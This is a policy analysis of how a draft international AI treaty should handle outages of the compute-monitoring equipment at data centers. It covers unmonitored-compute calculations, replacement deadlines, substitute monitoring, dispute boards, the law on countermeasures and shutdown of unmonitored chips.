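Suppose a host blames network taps for an outage at a data center with 100,000 AI chips. It disconnects all the taps, gets the chips running again, and takes 14 days to agree with the verifier on replacements. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. Fourteen days is 1,209,600 seconds, so during the gap the chips can perform

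100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1,209,600 ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Any run above 10²² would require approval and monitoring. During the 14-day gap, this data center could complete 48 runs of 10²⁴ operations each. By the draft's figures, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which this data center could match in 35 hours.

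The time available depends on how many chips are unmonitored:

| Unmonitored chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 27 hours | 11 days | 113 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

A real training run would need preparation, and some chips would fail during it. But a host that planned the gap in monitoring could have the data and code ready. Scher and colleagues call their numbers for the limits best guesses. If negotiators chose a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the same data center would need 29 days to reach it. Negotiators should therefore calculate the deadlines for restoring monitoring from the limit they adopt.

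A host could also spread one training run over many short gaps, saving the model at the end of each and continuing in the next. To prevent this, the treaty could give each data center a yearly allowance of unmonitored computing. An allowance of 10²³ operations would be about 69,000 chip-hours. If a typical gateway failure left 256 chips running unmonitored for four hours, the data center could have 67 such failures a year within this allowance, which should be enough to cover genuine breakdowns.

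### Disconnecting a device in an emergency

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no rule on disconnecting monitoring equipment in an emergency. Its closest provision lets a state move AI chips for safety or security reasons before giving notice. The state must then notify the treaty's technical body and Executive Council as soon as practicable, and the technical body checks that the move happened as reported. The same procedure would suit disconnecting a network tap that starts smoking, but "as soon as practicable" is too vague when a large data center could exceed the draft's lower limits within an hour.

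The operator might have a narrow emergency right to disconnect a device that is on fire, endangers people, or has stopped traffic that no permitted backup can carry. It would then have 30 minutes to tell the verifier which device it disconnected, why, and which chips were still running. Suspected spying or an unpaid claim would not justify disconnecting a device.

A host that suspects an attack through the taps will want to disconnect all of them at once, and making it wait would be unreasonable. The treaty could allow the host to disconnect them, provided the chips behind the taps stay off until other monitoring is in place. In a real outage, keeping the chips off costs the host little at first, because chips without a network connection earn nothing anyway. A host that wants to run its chips without the taps would gain nothing by claiming an emergency.

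The host could still stage small emergencies, for instance by overloading a gateway and then disconnecting it. Each incident would allow only a few hours of unmonitored work on a few hundred chips, and the yearly allowance would limit the total. If the verifier treated every disconnection as a violation, technicians might hesitate to unplug a burning device. Reviewers should judge each disconnection by what the technicians could see at the time.

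### Preserving the device

Once the operator has disconnected the device, both sides should seal and preserve it as evidence. It should stay out of service during the dispute, and nobody should have to wait for it to be examined before installing a replacement.

Either side could use the duty to preserve evidence to cause delay. A host might end monitoring while appearing careful, by declaring every gateway of the same model to be evidence and locking them all away. A verifier might keep a rival's chips idle for weeks by insisting that nobody touch the surrounding racks. The duty should therefore cover only the failed device, its cables and its logs, with perhaps 48 hours to photograph and test the surrounding equipment. The verifier also should not be able to withhold a replacement until the host returns the failed device.

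### Substitute monitoring

A verifier that loses one type of device can still get information from other sources. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself, although the technical ones still need a lot of development.

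Some substitutes are much better than others. A power sensor can easily show whether a chip is on but is less reliable at showing what the chip is computing. An inspector standing beside a running server learns even less about the computation. Inspectors are more useful for watching a technician install a spare or lock a circuit breaker.

The fastest good substitute is a spare gateway that both sides have already tested and sealed in a cabinet at the data center. If the host suspects a flaw in that model, an identical spare will not reassure the host, so the verifier could instead use a passive splitter, which has no firmware to crash, together with power sensors. These would miss some ways of smuggling out data, but that seems tolerable for a week or two.

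Another option is to prevent training by limiting bandwidth, which Scher and colleagues would let the technical body do. The operator could load its models and then replace the fast cables with slow ones while an inspector watched. The operator could then keep serving customers but could not practically train a large model. After a restart, it would have to reconnect the fast cables and reload its models with an inspector present again.

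The draft suggests that verification teams should be able to reach any monitored site within 12 hours from an international airport. In that time, 100,000 running chips could perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would exceed the main limit, so inspectors would need to live nearby.

A host could reject every substitute as unsafe, or accept a weak one and prolong the dispute to keep that device in place permanently. The verifier might use the outage to bring in devices the host refused in the original negotiations. A ranked list of substitutes in the facility agreement would prevent much of this. Both sides would vet each substitute in advance, the host would have to accept the best one available, and permission to use it would expire after 30 days.

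### Deadlines for a replacement

The treaty should set one deadline for the verifier to supply a replacement and another for the host to let technicians install it. The verifier might have four hours to provide a spare stored on site and 72 hours to bring one from elsewhere. The host might then have two hours to give the technicians access.

These deadlines are much shorter than those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to clarify it. That is quick for diplomacy, but 100,000 running chips could perform 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 36 hours and 1.7 × 10²⁵ in five days. For a data center of this size, the draft's timetable would be safe only if the unmonitored chips stayed off during that time.

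Separate deadlines make it easier to see who is causing a delay. A host could stall by finding a problem with a technician's visa, much as Russia cited travel restrictions when it stopped New START inspections. A verifier could ship the replacement slowly because it benefits from a rival's data center sitting idle. By Cankaya's revenue estimate, 100,000 chips serving customers would earn about $39 million a day.

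Whichever side misses its deadline should bear the cost of the idle chips. If that is the verifier, it should pay whatever caused the original outage, and without the usual cap on liability. Storing some spares in a third country, with technicians both sides have approved, would make it harder for either side to stall.

### Keeping the claim separate

A host should be able to file a damage claim immediately after the outage, but the claim should not change any of these deadlines. Accepting a new tap would not weaken the claim, and supplying one would not be an admission that the old tap was defective.

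The nuclear safeguards model has a useful rule for keeping verification going during a dispute. Under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board of Governors can decide, on a report from the Director General, that an action by a state is "essential and urgent" for verification. It can then call on the state to act without delay, even if a dispute procedure has already started, so the state can't postpone the action by asking for arbitration.

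Paragraph 18 would be harder to use in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. If the disputed data center were in one of those countries, its government could block an urgent order to restore monitoring. The treaty itself should therefore impose the duty to accept a substitute, without a new vote. That duty should cover only the substitutes on the agreed list, because otherwise a verifier could claim that any additional access it wanted was urgent.

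Procedures that nobody uses may also fail in a crisis. Fisher and Mayhew write in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* that neither the IAEA nor any state has ever used the arbitration clause in a safeguards agreement. They expect that a first request would be highly political and that a loss could seriously damage either side's reputation.

Construction dispute boards are a better model because people use them for ordinary problems. FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts for large building projects. The contractor normally has to keep building during a dispute while a small independent board makes an interim decision. Under the 1999 form quoted in Fenwick Elliott's *Enforcement of DAB decisions under the 1999 FIDIC*, both sides must promptly carry out that decision unless a settlement or an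 arbitral award later revises it. According to Pinsent Masons, the 2017 form keeps this duty even if one side formally objects, and generally allows arbitration 28 days after the objection.

A monitoring board could consist of three engineers who visit the data center several times a year and already know the equipment. After an outage, the member on call would answer narrow questions, such as whether a spare is safe to connect or whether a substitute is good enough for the chips to run. The answer would bind both sides immediately, and if it was wrong, the claims panel could award compensation later. Dispute boards under FIDIC construction contracts usually have 84 days to decide. A monitoring board should have about 12 hours, which seems feasible if it does not have to determine what caused the outage.

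Fenwick Elliott's *FIDIC Dispute Adjudication Boards* describes a construction case in which the board was still not in place 18 months after the contractor first tried to start the procedure. The contractor went to arbitration instead, and a majority of the tribunal allowed it. A host could stall in the same way by never naming its board member, so both sides should appoint the board before anyone installs the equipment. The verifier could overload the board with requests for more access, which is a good reason to limit the questions the board can answer.

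The duty to keep building also has exceptions. Howard Kennedy's *Table of FIDIC Cases* (2023) describes a contractor that gave four days' notice that it would suspend work over an unpaid bill. The court found the contractor entitled to suspend work and refused to order it to continue. A host should not have a similar right to suspend monitoring. If an escrow account pays overdue awards promptly, an honest host will have much less reason to want that right.

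### Retaliation under international law

Without a clear rule in the treaty, a host that is waiting for compensation might argue that international law lets it remove the taps. Under some conditions, a state may take a countermeasure, which means withholding something it owes another state to make that state stop a wrong or repair the harm. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out those conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

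First, the host can take countermeasures only if the verifier has actually broken an obligation. According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Countermeasures*, a state that misjudges this acts "at its peril". The host has no grounds to retaliate if the tap wore out and its failure broke no rule, but it has a much stronger case if the verifier refuses to pay a binding award.

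A state may direct a countermeasure only at the state responsible for the wrong. In a treaty with many members, the host probably owes monitoring to all of them, so a dispute with one verifier would not excuse the host from its obligation to the others. Under the International Law Commission's commentary (2001), a host also cannot justify retaliating against an international organization's officials as a countermeasure against another state.

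The response must also be proportionate, though it need not match the wrong exactly. A tribunal allowed the United States to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles after France refused to let an American airline change to a different-sized plane in London. But the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, in a dispute over a joint dam project, was disproportionate. Removing every tap from a data center because one caused a ten-minute outage would probably be disproportionate too.

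Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. A monitoring gap seems to fail this test, because nobody can go back and observe what the chips did. The host could reply that the Commission does not treat the duty as absolute. The Commission gives the similar example of a duty to notify others of an activity in advance, which a state can no longer meet once it has carried out the activity. If the host has a more reversible option, such as withholding a payment, it should still choose that.

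The procedural rules for countermeasures give monitoring some further protection. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require an injured state to demand compliance, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate before it takes countermeasures. The state must suspend them if the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a tribunal that can make binding decisions. This would cover many outages, since service is often back by the time the panel meets. But a state may skip the notice and the offer to negotiate if it takes urgent measures to preserve its rights, and a host could easily claim urgency.

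A treaty can avoid most of these arguments by excluding countermeasures, as the Commission's articles allow. It should state that no party may suspend monitoring because of an outage, a claim or an unpaid award. It should also bar a verifier from withholding compensation in retaliation for a missing tap.

The host might also argue that the outage released it from the treaty. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend or terminate a treaty after a *material breach*. The text reproduced by AALCO, an Asian and African legal organization, defines this as repudiating the treaty without a valid reason or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Deliberate sabotage by the verifier might qualify, but a defective tap almost never would.

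Removing the taps would probably be a material breach by the host, because the other members rely on monitoring to know that the limits are holding. They might then suspend their own obligations, and the treaty could collapse over a single data center. A specific rule in the treaty would override Article 60, so drafters could provide that a gap in monitoring is not a material breach as long as the unmonitored chips are off. A host that wanted to invoke Article 60 would normally have to give three months' notice under Article 65, except in cases of special urgency.

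### Powering down unmonitored chips

Scher and colleagues would require chips to stay off if the technical body decides that verification cannot provide enough assurance. Inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that the chips remain off. This is a sensible consequence for a missed deadline because it removes the danger without requiring proof that the host was cheating. But an Executive Council veto could block this decision too, so the treaty should make the shutdown automatic when the deadline passes.

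The shutdown should cover only the chips that no adequate device is monitoring. The operator would open the circuit breakers, both sides would lock and seal them, and power sensors would confirm that the load had fallen to zero.

Scher and colleagues also mention remote deactivation, and even switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Using these in an outage dispute would be a mistake, because a faulty or hacked switch could cause the kind of outage that hosts fear. Baker and colleagues urge caution with monitoring tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them. A manual breaker is slower, but it can be operated within minutes, which is fast enough.

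The greatest danger is that a verifier would abuse the rule to stop a rival's work. It could disable its own tap and fail to send a replacement, and the treaty would then require the data center to shut down. Making the verifier pay for the idle time might not deter it, so the host should be able to install the sealed spare with a neutral engineer present, even if the verifier objects. If the spare worked, the chips could restart.

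A host could try to keep chips running by saying, sometimes truthfully, that a hospital or an emergency service depends on them. The treaty could let the host run one group of 256 chips for essential services while the rest stayed off. That group would need 11 days to reach even the lower limit for further training of an existing model, so the board would have time to arrange a substitute.

If the host refuses to power down, the treaty should treat the refusal itself as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume that a host refusing to cooperate is hiding something worse, as in nuclear nonproliferation, or the treaty could define the refusal as a procedural violation. The second approach is better here because nobody has to guess what the chips were doing.

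A monitoring gap could escalate a dispute quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows cyber operations and military strikes as a last resort against suspected work on superintelligence, and a verifier looking for an excuse to attack could point to the gap. The treaty should say that a missed deadline alone never justifies a cyber operation or a strike.

### When a host is determined to leave

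None of these rules can stop a government that has decided to leave the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips. A government that wants to build a forbidden model could ignore these requirements. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give North Korea as an example.

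Automatic consequences will also sometimes punish honest hosts. Suppose monitoring devices at all data centers need 200 urgent replacements a year, and two of these cases are pretexts. If storms, customs delays and mistakes cause 3% of the honest cases to miss the deadline, honest hosts will miss about six deadlines a year. Even if both pretext cases also miss the deadline, honest hosts will account for three quarters of the failures.

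The automatic consequence of a missed deadline should be mild and reversible. The unmonitored chips should be turned off, but the missed deadline should not count as evidence of cheating or bring sanctions. Even so, an honest host could lose several million dollars because a truck broke down. The monitoring board should be able to grant one short extension if the chips stay off, and the claims panel could compensate the host later if the verifier caused the delay.

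The rules can still make a pretext harder to use. An honest host has little reason to reject a sealed spare, then a passive splitter, and then a temporary shutdown. Each refusal makes a technical explanation less believable. Other governments could see from the board's records when the host refused and what reason it gave.

Using a pretext would also be slower and more expensive. A host that followed the rules while it argued about the taps would have to leave 100,000 chips idle. Over 14 days it would give up about $547 million in revenue and could do no secret training. To use the chips, it would have to break the rules openly. If it refused both the spare and the shutdown in the first four hours, the verifier would find out roughly three hours before the chips could reach the main training limit.
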